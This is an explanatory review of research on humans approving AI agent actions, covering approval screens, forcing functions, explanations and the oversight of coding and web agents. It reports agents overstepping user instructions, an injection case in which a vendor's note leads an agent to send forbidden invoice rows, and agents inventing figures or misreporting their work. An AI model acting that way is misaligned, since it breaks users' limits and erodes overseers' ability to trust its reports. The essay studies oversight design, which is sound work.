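Users could also reduce the number of prompts by writing their own rules in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants' own rules stopped less overreach than either approval of each action or automated review. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still received prompts, and they then approved most of the actions that went too far.

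### Adding friction

Mitchell and colleagues also want limits on what agents may do alone, and they support reviewing related actions in a batch. They worry more than Anthropic does about people who rarely have to intervene, because those people gradually lose the skill and the knowledge of the task that intervening requires. They would therefore deliberately make important approvals harder. Reviewers might record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

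Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions because they make a person think before proceeding. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three of them in an online experiment with 199 participants. Each participant looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave suggestions that were wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click to see it.

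When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time if they faced a forcing function. Forcing functions raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people who worked without any AI got 49% right on the same questions. Across all questions, including those where the AI's suggestion was good, forcing functions did not improve performance. They may have led some people to reject good advice as well as bad, which in an approval system would lower the legitimate approval rate. Participants also found the versions with forcing functions more complex, and the benefits went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

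A more recent experiment is closer to approving an agent's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft, some of them with deliberate errors. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

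The group that examined assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and significantly less often than the "what if" group. But no group differed significantly from the people who answered no questions, and one of the adjusted analyses linked the questions about assumptions to less accurate feedback. Users' opinions are a poor guide to which kind of friction works, since participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful even though that group had accepted the most faulty work.

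These experiments modestly support adding friction. Neither tested shell commands or hundreds of requests a day, and people who had to type a reason 200 times would probably start pasting the same one. Forming an independent view first also makes little sense for a single command, because the reviewer would have to work out the agent's next step and might as well do the task themselves. Friction is more practical for a few consequential decisions, so someone has to cut the number of requests first.

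Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. An employer could use this to repeat Anthropic's test on its own staff and code, which would remove two of the main doubts about the original test. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the results to judge employees' performance.

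### Too little information, or too many requests?

Anthropic's testers could see the dangerous command on the screen, and the request alone gave them enough information to justify refusing it. Most approved it anyway, and later testers did so more often, even though the prompts contained no more information. Adding three paragraphs to every prompt would probably have made things worse, because people would have had more to skip.

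The reviewer who approves "python3 setup.py" has too little information. Even if it is the only request of the day and they study it for ten minutes, they can't learn from the prompt what the script will do. Fewer prompts would not help, but a list of the files the agent had changed would. The one-line request to send report.csv has the same problem.

A company that wants to improve its prompts therefore needs to know which failure it has. It can find out by planting some bad requests that are obvious from the prompt and others that are not. If reviewers miss the obvious ones, the company should ask less often. If they catch those but miss the others, it should change what the prompt shows.

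### Plans and single commands

Claude Code can also propose a plan for a whole task and wait for approval before it edits anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan usually takes longer to read than a command, so people are sometimes willing to engage with a longer briefing.

Part of the difference arises because refusing a plan doesn't mean the same thing as refusing a command. The button for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning", and the user then tells Claude what to change. Many of the 39% are probably requests for a different approach, such as using another library, and are unrelated to danger. People who ask for a plan may also be more careful than average or have harder tasks. The figure therefore can't show that users catch 39% of bad plans, or even that they spot bad plans better than bad commands.

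Still, plans have some advantages. They arrive less often, and before the agent has done much work, so mistakes are easy to correct. They also describe the task in terms closer to the user's goals, so someone who can't judge a line of shell code can often tell that the agent has misunderstood the assignment. Because plans have all of these advantages at once, the contrast between 39% and 3% can't show how much each contributes.

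*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, describes systems that replace step-by-step prompts with one decision on a plan. But the agent may later depart from the plan. In the invoice case, the user could have approved a sensible plan to match the invoices, calculate the totals and send them to the auditor. The agent would then have read the vendor's note and copied the raw rows with no further approval. Devin, another coding agent, adds a second checkpoint where the user reviews the finished code. A similar check on report.csv would have to come before the agent sends it, because the disclosure can't be undone once the auditor has read the file.

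## An experiment with four approval screens

A checkpoint just before the agent sends report.csv helps only if the reviewer can see from the screen what is wrong with the file. In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues published a comparison of four screens for approving actions like this, including their own design, the Cumulative Consent Ledger.

Eighty volunteers recruited through social media took part, 20 for each screen. After two practice trials, each volunteer approved or denied 12 requests from an agent, six of which broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions. The scenarios involved email and calendars, cloud documents and purchasing, and the agent took up to 12 steps in each. Two-thirds of the unsafe requests were cumulative violations like the invoice case. In the rest, the violation was visible in the request itself.

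Each screen added something to the one before:

- The short prompt gave a brief description of the action.
- The exact-arguments screen added the inputs to the tool, such as the file and the recipient.
- The full log added the user's original instruction and every recorded step in order of time.
- The ledger had the same facts as the full log, but arranged them around the consequence of the action.

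For the invoices, the ledger begins with an exact quote of the user's restriction, followed by the history of report.csv and the details of the pending transfer. A statement just above the buttons begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that sending it would transfer the file to the approved auditor. The screen highlights the two steps behind this statement, and the reviewer can open them. The full log also contains both steps but doesn't connect them.

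| | Short prompt | Exact arguments | Full log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate approval rate | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
| Calibration (Brier score) | 0.210 | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.143 |

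The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task felt, and higher means more demanding. The Brier score averages the squared difference between people's confidence and whether they were right. Lower is better, and someone who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25.

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the short prompt to the ledger, while legitimate approvals fell by about six points. The gap between the two rates grew from 37 points to 62, so people with the fuller screens were better at telling good requests from bad ones. But they took about twice as long and found the work much harder.

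Approval rates were similar in a separate experiment with a fairly simple screen. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people approved or denied every action in a simulated day, using plain-language descriptions that included the data, recipient or amount involved. They approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task and 94% of those the task required, compared with 43% and 90% on the exact-arguments screen.

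### The same facts in a different arrangement

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 31 points overall, and about 22 points of that fall came between the short prompt and the full log.

The comparison between the full log and the ledger is more unusual because it holds the amount of information constant. Hossain and colleagues put no facts in the ledger that were missing from the log, and the ledger never labels an action a violation. If reviewers do better with the ledger, it can't be because it gave them more information.

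They approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment for the type of task, the length of the workflow and the order of the trials, the estimated rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger. Under the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between 19.7 points lower and 3.8 points higher (the 95% credible interval), a range that includes no difference. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, there is about a 90% chance under the model that the ledger is better than the log by any amount.

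The sample was too small to settle this. Reliably detecting a true difference of 8.3 points would take around 460 unsafe decisions per screen, even if every decision were independent. In this experiment, each screen had only 120, made by 20 people. A few unusually careful volunteers could account for much of a ten-decision difference, and the paper doesn't say that people were assigned to screens at random.

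The estimates for comprehension and legitimate approvals are equally uncertain. The only clear difference is in speed. The ledger saved 5.4 seconds per decision compared with the log, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 that barely excludes zero. The ledger therefore probably takes reviewers no more time than the log, which is a modest reason to prefer it even if it turns out not to affect unsafe approvals.

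The comparison also tests the ledger's three changes together. The ledger moves the instruction, highlights some steps and adds a sentence about the consequence, and any one of these could account for most of the benefit. The added sentence arguably goes beyond rearranging the information in the log. It states that the pending file contains the forbidden rows, which a reader of the log has to infer, and it appears below the words "summary totals only", so it comes close to telling the reader what to do.

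### Four design principles

The ledger restates the user's instruction word for word, so that the reviewer doesn't have to judge the request against a memory of it.

The approval applies only to the exact action reviewed. The screen shows the actual tool, file and recipient, and the system checks again if any of them changes after the review. Otherwise, the agent could send a different file from the one the reviewer approved.

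It states the combined effect of the pending action and the earlier steps in one place. Exact arguments alone can fail to show the effect, as in the reports about shell commands that Zhong and colleagues analysed.

Finally, to guard against overreliance, it links the consequence to the steps that support it and marks where evidence is missing, so the human can check every claim.

The agent writes none of the briefing. A separate recorder logs the agent's calls, with their inputs and effects, and a tracker records which material went into each new file. The vendor's note could influence how the agent describes report.csv, but it can't change the recorder's log of what the agent did.

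Anthropic's tests of the automated approver in Claude Code offer some support for leaving out the agent's account. When the approver could also read the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, it did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The tests involved a model rather than a person, but people can also be persuaded by a plausible excuse.

A recorder doesn't make the briefing neutral, because someone still has to design the rules that turn the record into a sentence. The ledger's tracker is deliberately cautious, so a new file inherits the history of everything the agent read to make it, whether or not the agent copied the contents. But correct summary totals also come from raw invoice rows, so a statement that the attachment "was built from" those rows could be true of a file that contains only totals. That statement might lead the reviewer to refuse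 what the user asked for. The ledger's records distinguish copied material from derived material, and the sentence on the screen has to preserve that distinction.

### Dependencies across several steps

Reviewers with the ledger approved fewer unsafe requests than those with the log, both when the violation was visible in the request (7 of 40 against 10 of 40) and when it depended on earlier steps (22 of 80 against 29 of 80). In workflows with 12 steps, where a log takes the most work to read, reviewers with the ledger approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests and those with the log approved 20 of 60.

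When violations ran through a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either screen. An agent might, for example, copy supplier rows into a working sheet, use the sheet in a report, put the report in an archive and then share the archive. A single sentence about the archive either leaves out the middle of this chain or becomes hard to follow. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram of where the file came from, or a derivation that the reviewer can follow one step at a time.

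Their explanation is plausible, but the results don't show that the ledger did badly on these cases. Reviewers using the ledger approved 23% of them, about the same as their rate for all unsafe requests. Reviewers using the log did better than usual, approving 23% instead of 32.5%. The chains may have been easier to spot in a chronological list than the researchers expected, or the drop may be noise. With 30 decisions on each screen, two or three different answers would shift a rate by 7 to 10 percentage points.

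### Ten thousand requests

Half of the requests in the experiment should have been refused, and an ordinary user would stop using an agent that made so many bad requests. To see how the four screens might perform in practice, we can assume that reviewers receive 10,000 requests, 100 of them unsafe, and behave exactly as people did in the study.

| | Unsafe requests approved (of 100) | Legitimate requests refused (of 9,900) | Hours of reviewing |
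|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 55 | 825 | 45 |
| Exact arguments | 43 | 990 | 65 |
| Full log | 33 | 1,238 | 107 |
| Ledger | 24 | 1,403 | 92 |

With the ledger, reviewers stop about 31 more unsafe actions than with the short prompt, but they also refuse about 578 more legitimate ones and spend about 47 more hours reading. That is roughly 19 extra mistaken refusals and an hour and a half of extra reading for each additional unsafe action stopped.

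In a sample of 10,000 with the experiment's even split, the same rates would mean 1,542 more unsafe actions stopped and 292 more mistaken refusals. The two calculations use the same screens and people and differ only in the number of unsafe requests.

In the experiment, people made the right decision 80.8% of the time with the ledger and 68.3% with the short prompt. If 1% of requests were unsafe, the ranking would reverse, with 85.7% correct decisions for the ledger and 91.2% for the short prompt. A refusal would also be a poor sign that something was wrong, because about 19 out of 20 refusals would be mistakes on any of the four screens.

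Whether the ledger is worth using again depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and a mistaken refusal does little harm if the user can look again and approve a minute later. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) contains a similar calculation for AI overseers. When half the work was flawed, showing the overseer a detailed trace was worthwhile only if a missed error was about 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

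The 1% figure is an assumption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of about a million tool calls by agents were irreversible. But users presumably want most irreversible actions, and products tend to ask for approval only before the more consequential steps, so the share of requests that deserve refusal could be well above or below 1%.

The hours are also approximate, because they are the median time multiplied by 10,000, while the true total depends on the mean, which a few very slow decisions can raise. The calculation also assumes that someone reading the 9,000th request takes as long as a volunteer reading the ninth.

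### Would people behave the same way?

The calculation depends most on the assumption that approval rates would hold outside the sample, in which half the requests were unsafe. There is good evidence from other tasks that they wouldn't.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues on visual search, the kind of task an airport baggage screener does. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. As targets became rarer, people became much more reluctant to report one, missing more targets and typically raising fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not change consistently.

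If reviewers shift in the same way, both columns of mistakes in the table are wrong. If their willingness to refuse fell as much as it did for Wolfe's searchers, and their ability to spot a bad request stayed the same, then under the standard model of such decisions the short prompt would stop about 14 of the 100 unsafe actions and the ledger about 40. The ledger would cause only about 115 extra mistaken refusals, not 578. That is a better trade-off than the simple calculation suggests, but the ledger would still be a weak safeguard, since about 60 unsafe actions would get through.

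The 86 that get past the short prompt happen to match the rate in Anthropic's study, where testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. Each session in that study contained only one dangerous command, and testers had time to get used to approving. The tasks are too different for the match to confirm anything, but it suggests that 55% is optimistic for a short prompt in daily use.

The size of the shift is open to doubt. Caruso and colleagues found that it was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, but someone who approves a bad request at work may never find out. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias. Looking for a weapon in an X-ray is also quite different from reading about a spreadsheet.

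The effect also occurs in tasks other than searching for objects. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from students who classified pictures of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51% of the cancerous ones on average, although the researchers had told them the proportion. Taking the majority view of seven students slightly increased the miss rate, because the students shared the same bias. A company that responds to rare violations by adding more reviewers could have the same problem.

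In a later experiment on a commercial labelling platform, Epping and colleagues mixed in test images with known answers. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the test images were cancerous than when a fifth were. Planting errors for reviewers to find, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, might have the same effect if the company told reviewers afterwards which ones they had missed.

Evidence from work with agents is thinner. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after one where the agent had visibly failed. When the agent completed a task correctly in between, they resolved 1 of 11. These numbers are very small, but if alertness fades that quickly, volunteers who saw a bad request every other time had unusually good conditions for catching the next one.

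The kind of violation matters as well as how often it occurs. Yan's participants used the same screen, but 30 of 34 approved a call to the airport that nobody had asked for, while only 7 of 34 approved a public post about the user's travels. The unsafe approval rate depends on both the screen and the set of requests, so a company that faces other kinds of violation should expect different rates.

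### The volunteers and the missing test

Hossain and colleagues didn't pay their participants or preregister the analysis, and they describe the results as exploratory. Without preregistration to fix the main comparison before anyone saw the data, readers can't rule out that the researchers chose among several reasonable analyses, although someone trying to impress would not choose an inconclusive main result. Participants could have been less careful because they had no money at stake, or more careful because people willing to spend 20 minutes on approval requests without being paid may be unusually motivated. Professional reviewers might do better because they know the work, or worse because they have seen so many harmless requests.

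The volunteers also hadn't written the instructions themselves, and the short prompt and the exact-arguments screen didn't display them. A real user who typed "summary totals only" an hour ago might remember it, so the fuller screens may help people who supervise their own agents less. They could help just as much when an employee approves requests on behalf of others.

The study's most serious gap is that every consequence statement was correct. A real system will sometimes lack part of the record or misread it, and the screen might then list a file as containing only totals when it contains the raw rows. Reviewers who have come to rely on the statement may not open the evidence, so the ledger could perform worse than the log. Hossain and colleagues say a follow-up study needs to test wrong or incomplete summaries.

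The improvement in calibration offers little reassurance on this point, because people weren't shown any false statements. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found in a small study with 12 participants that a reorganised display of an agent's work helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. With this display, people who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

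## Mazes and web agents: when an explanation makes checking cheaper

A well-organised display can make people surer of a wrong answer, and researchers had found a similar problem with AI explanations before agents were in common use. They had hoped that people who could see the reason for an AI's answer would notice when the reason was bad. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 people. Participants either classified beer and book reviews as positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. An AI suggested an answer each time. Some participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI or, for the logic questions, gave a written argument.

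Earlier experiments found that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in those experiments was usually much better at the task than the people. In one, people working alone told fake reviews from real ones with 51% accuracy, people with the AI's help reached 75%, and the AI alone reached 87%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their scores. Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so agreeing blindly with the AI would not improve people's scores.

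People helped by the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations gave no significant improvement over showing how confident the AI was. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In an approval system, that would raise both the legitimate approval rate and the unsafe approval rate.

### The cost of a check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it, often without noticing. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the AI's answer. An explanation reduces overreliance only when it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

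The comparison comes down to a simple inequality. Checking is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the proposal is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error, L is what the reviewer would lose by approving a wrong proposal, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose that 1 in 100 requests like the one to send report.csv is bad, and that approving a bad one leads to two hours of apologies and repairs for the user. A check that always reveals the problem then saves 72 seconds on average (1/100 × 1 × 120 minutes). It's therefore worth following a link to the raw rows, which takes ten seconds, but not tracing the file by hand, which takes three minutes. The agent's paragraph of justification also takes ten seconds to read, but if it would reveal the problem only one time in 20, reading it saves less than four seconds on average.

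L covers only the reviewer's own losses. If most of the harm falls on the suppliers, a reviewer who thinks only about their own time will check too little. A sensible person will also skip most checks when p is small, because bad requests are rare.

An explanation can also change how likely an error seems. If a fluent paragraph makes the agent look competent, the reviewer lowers their estimate of p and sees less reason to check, although the agent makes as many mistakes as before. This might have happened to the participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiments.

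*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) turns the account into a rule for reviewing agents' code: "Verification must be cheaper than uncritical acceptance." The rule makes sense only if "cheaper" also counts the expected damage from errors, because accepting takes one click and no check takes less effort than that.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five online experiments with 731 people. Participants had to pick which of a maze's four possible exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people in pilot studies (83.5%). Participants practised with feedback, then did the main set of mazes without it.

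The mazes were easy (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) or hard (50 × 50). Some participants saw only the AI's suggestion. Others also saw its route, either as a highlighted path or as written directions ("left, left, up, right, down"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

The table gives the main estimates of how much each change reduced overreliance, as coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points. A larger number means a larger reduction, and an interval that includes zero is compatible with no effect.

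| Change | Mazes | Reduction in overreliance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of suggestion alone | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted path instead of suggestion alone | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted path instead of suggestion alone | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
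| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents per maze instead of 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The highlighted path clearly helped only in the hard mazes. In an easy maze, people could find the exit themselves about as quickly as they could check the AI's route. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the path to help in the medium mazes too, but the interval for those mazes includes both no effect and a fair-sized one.

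The written directions gave the same route as the highlighted path, but people who had them accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), this was true at every level of difficulty, because following the directions took as much effort as solving the maze. The directions didn't increase overreliance either.

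In a further test with the hard mazes, the highlighted path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, which made the mistake obvious. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw it. The program that coloured the path also already had the location of the AI's mistake. An approval system with the same information about a bad request could block it without asking a human.

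The bonus results fit the inequality less well. At the study's basic pay of $4 for 20 minutes, a perfect check was worth roughly half a minute of work when a correct answer earned 50 cents, and less than a second when it earned one cent. But the people who rejected every wrong suggestion marked in blue could not earn a bonus. They presumably wanted to get the answer right, and some participants said they enjoyed the mazes.

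The last experiment measured how much pay participants would give up for an explanation. They could work with the AI's suggestion alone for 100 credits, worth 10 cents in the medium mazes, or accept fewer credits to see its route as well. They gave up about 19 more credits to see the route as a highlighted path than as written directions, and about 17 more to see it in a medium maze than in an easy one.

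### How far to trust the maze results

Before they turned to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues preregistered two similar studies with questions about Wikipedia passages. They stopped both early because the effects did not look large, and they suspect that even five paragraphs were easy to skim for the answer. They also attribute the medium-maze results to the task not being hard enough. They suggest that Bansal and colleagues got their results because judging a review was too easy and the arguments about the logic questions were too complicated.

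Any of these reasons could be right. But the account is hard to refute if researchers can decide after seeing the results that a task was too easy or an explanation too difficult. A better test would measure how long people take to do the task and to check the explanation, then use those times to predict where explanations will help.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* offers some support from other tasks. In it, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and another 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, and full explanations reduced it further. People can check the answers to both tasks themselves.

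The maze explanations were also unusually good because they always showed the AI's route accurately, including where it failed. An agent that writes its own account could leave out the step where it went wrong. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that developers have few methods that make an answer much easier to check than to work out, and that "maybe we need to build some".

### Answers that a reviewer can verify

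*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the stronger claim that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where the explanation allowed verification, people and the AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they didn't, and in the remaining three they did, but they did just as well without the explanation. All 29 results fit the claim, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of judgement.

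They compare the maze to computer science problems that are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, a computer can take a very long time to find out whether three colours are enough to colour every point in a network so that no two connected points match. Checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each connection once. The AI can find the solution and leave the person to check it.

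Whether an explanation makes an answer easier to check depends on the question as well as the format. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted source, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If it says that a film review is positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still doesn't know that the review ends by calling the film terrible. They would have to read the whole review to find out, which was the original task.

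For some questions, no explanation lets a person check the AI's answer before they have to decide. A judge can learn that an AI gave a lot of weight to age when predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, but nobody can check the prediction until later. Many approval requests are partly like this. When an agent asks to send a file to an auditor, the reviewer can verify the file and the recipient, but not whether the auditor will keep the contents confidential.

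Verification can also work in only one direction. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the human knows that the route is bad, but not that the exit is unreachable. Similarly, a single raw invoice row in report.csv proves that the file breaks the user's instruction, but a clean first page doesn't prove that the rest is clean.

Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits in which the task is to find the nearest one. They predict that showing the AI's route to its chosen exit won't help much, because a valid route may not be the shortest. They predict that showing the shortest route to each exit will help. Similarly, an agent that claims to have picked the cheapest supplier would have to show the other quotes.

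They consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision, because a faithful account of a model's calculations is no help if nobody can follow it. Even a reason invented afterwards is useful if it points to a fact that settles the question. This argument is less convincing for approval requests, because the cause of an action can matter in itself. If the agent got the instruction to copy the raw rows from a vendor's note, the user needs to know that even if the file turns out to be harmless.

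Some evidence suggests that explanations can also help without verifying the AI's answer. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they predicted incomes and classified biographies with an AI's help. Overreliance increased when people saw which features had influenced the AI, but decreased when they saw two similar past cases with the AI's predictions and the correct answers. With the past cases, people also did better than either they or the AI did alone. Seeing a past mistake gives people a reason to be suspicious of the current answer, even though it can't prove that answer wrong. The sample was small, and most participants had a lot of experience with machine learning.

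### Small errors in a long trace

A maze has one answer and takes a minute or two, whereas an agent may spend an hour on a task with several acceptable results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that nearly all its evidence on human oversight predates agents that work for long periods. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied a setting closer to this kind of work in three studies of Magentic-UI, Microsoft's interface for supervising an agent that can browse the web, run code and handle files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

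In the first study, participants used the standard display, which lists the agent's plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots. They ran three tasks at once: adding a pizza to an online shopping cart, collecting tuna recipes in a spreadsheet, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Among the attempts that finished, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium answers were wrong.

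The aquarium errors were small but changed the answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket, so it estimated one. Only three of the participants in those attempts noticed, and none of them arrived at the correct figure. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed from the log that the agent had added three items, but the cart contained two.

The evidence of these errors was on the screen or one click away, as with the full log in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. But most participants found the material verbose or repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to "just trust it."

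### A reasonable process with a wrong answer

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter summaries by hand:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- The citation summary explained the answer in text, with links to screenshots.
- The specification listed what a correct answer had to satisfy, with a tick for each requirement met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

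Participants looked at finished tasks and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. The full trace was still available.

| | Flowchart | Citation summary | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct answers accepted | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time on wrong answers | 427 s | 294 s | 542 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One believed the result because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The flowchart encourages this kind of judgement. For the aquarium, it might show that the agent looked up the prices of daily tickets and annual passes and compared them, as most people would. But an agent can make mistakes while following a sensible plan, and a box labelled "look up prices" looks the same whether the agent found the youth price or made one up.

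The specification starts from the result, so an invented price could appear in its list of assumptions. Participants liked this list, and two used it to find errors. But they also found the specification disconnected from the agent's work. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart, and twice with the citation summary. Going back to the trace may partly explain why they caught more errors with the specification, and why they took longest with it.

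This result fits poorly with a simple version of the cost-benefit account, because the most effective summary was not the quickest to use. In terms of the inequality, the specification may have raised d, the chance of finding the error, more than it lowered c. Each design also had its own tasks, with only two wrong answers, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find.

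### Faster checking and false confidence

The third study compared the standard display with a new one that combined the specification with links into the trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Across the group, both displays were tested on the same tasks, and half the answers were wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the data. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When participants correctly identified an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display instead of 271 (g = −0.65). Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18).

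That rise amounts to two decisions out of 48. The published averages imply that participants found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the unsafe approval rate stayed at 46%. The rise came from two correct answers that they had rejected with the standard display.

Participants who missed an error were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 (g = 0.85). The ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers filled them in from the agent's own trace, so a requirement wrongly recorded there as met got a green tick. One participant said the system seemed completely confident because of the tick.

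These estimates are all rough because there were so few participants. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for the increase in confidence barely excludes it. Participants could also use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which few people would do in everyday use. This may have hidden differences between the displays.

Many participants checked whatever was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. An easy check helps little if it covers the wrong part of the answer, and when the answer passes, people may feel that they have checked enough.

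### Checking without finding the defect

*Looks Fine to Me*, a larger study published in October 2026, followed this process step by step as 36 people each supervised a coding agent through six short programming tasks. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

Of the 71 cases with usable results, participants fixed 28 (39%). Most of the failures were not due to a lack of activity:

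- In 65 cases, they did some checking beyond the required automatic checks.
- In 40, they examined a risk specific to the task.
- In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect.
- In 30, they recognised what the evidence meant.
- In 26, they then fixed the defect. They fixed two more through less targeted checking.

One task was to add up gym members' charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. The program would appear correct if a participant ran the provided example, asked the agent to check its work, or tested a cancelled charge. To find the bug, they had to either enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero, or read the code carefully.

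This was the easiest defect, and 9 of 12 people fixed it. Only 1 of 12 fixed a timetable program that wrongly merged two classes when one began as the other ended. Participants' confidence barely reflected such differences. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Longer checking may have helped them recognise it, but fixing a defect also takes time. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

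The cost-benefit account only partly explains these failures. An easier check helps people who skip checking because it takes too much effort, but most of these participants had already run tests and read code. They needed to know which test to run. In the inequality, their problem was a low d, and a button that made the standard tests run faster would not have changed it.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checking about as often (roughly 92% of cases before the feedback and 91% after), but more of it was relevant and they interpreted the results better. The study had no group without feedback, so familiarity with the tasks could account for some of the improvement.

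The researchers suggest that tools should show what a passed check establishes and which requirements nobody has tested. For the gym's charges, a tool could display "No test includes a refund" next to the green ticks. The reviewer could read that in two seconds and would know where to look. The study didn't test this suggestion, and a tool can flag a missing test only if it has a complete list of the requirements.

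Some participants tried to get the same help from the agent by asking it to handle unusual cases or to write the tests. This can work, but they still needed to know which cases the agent had left out.

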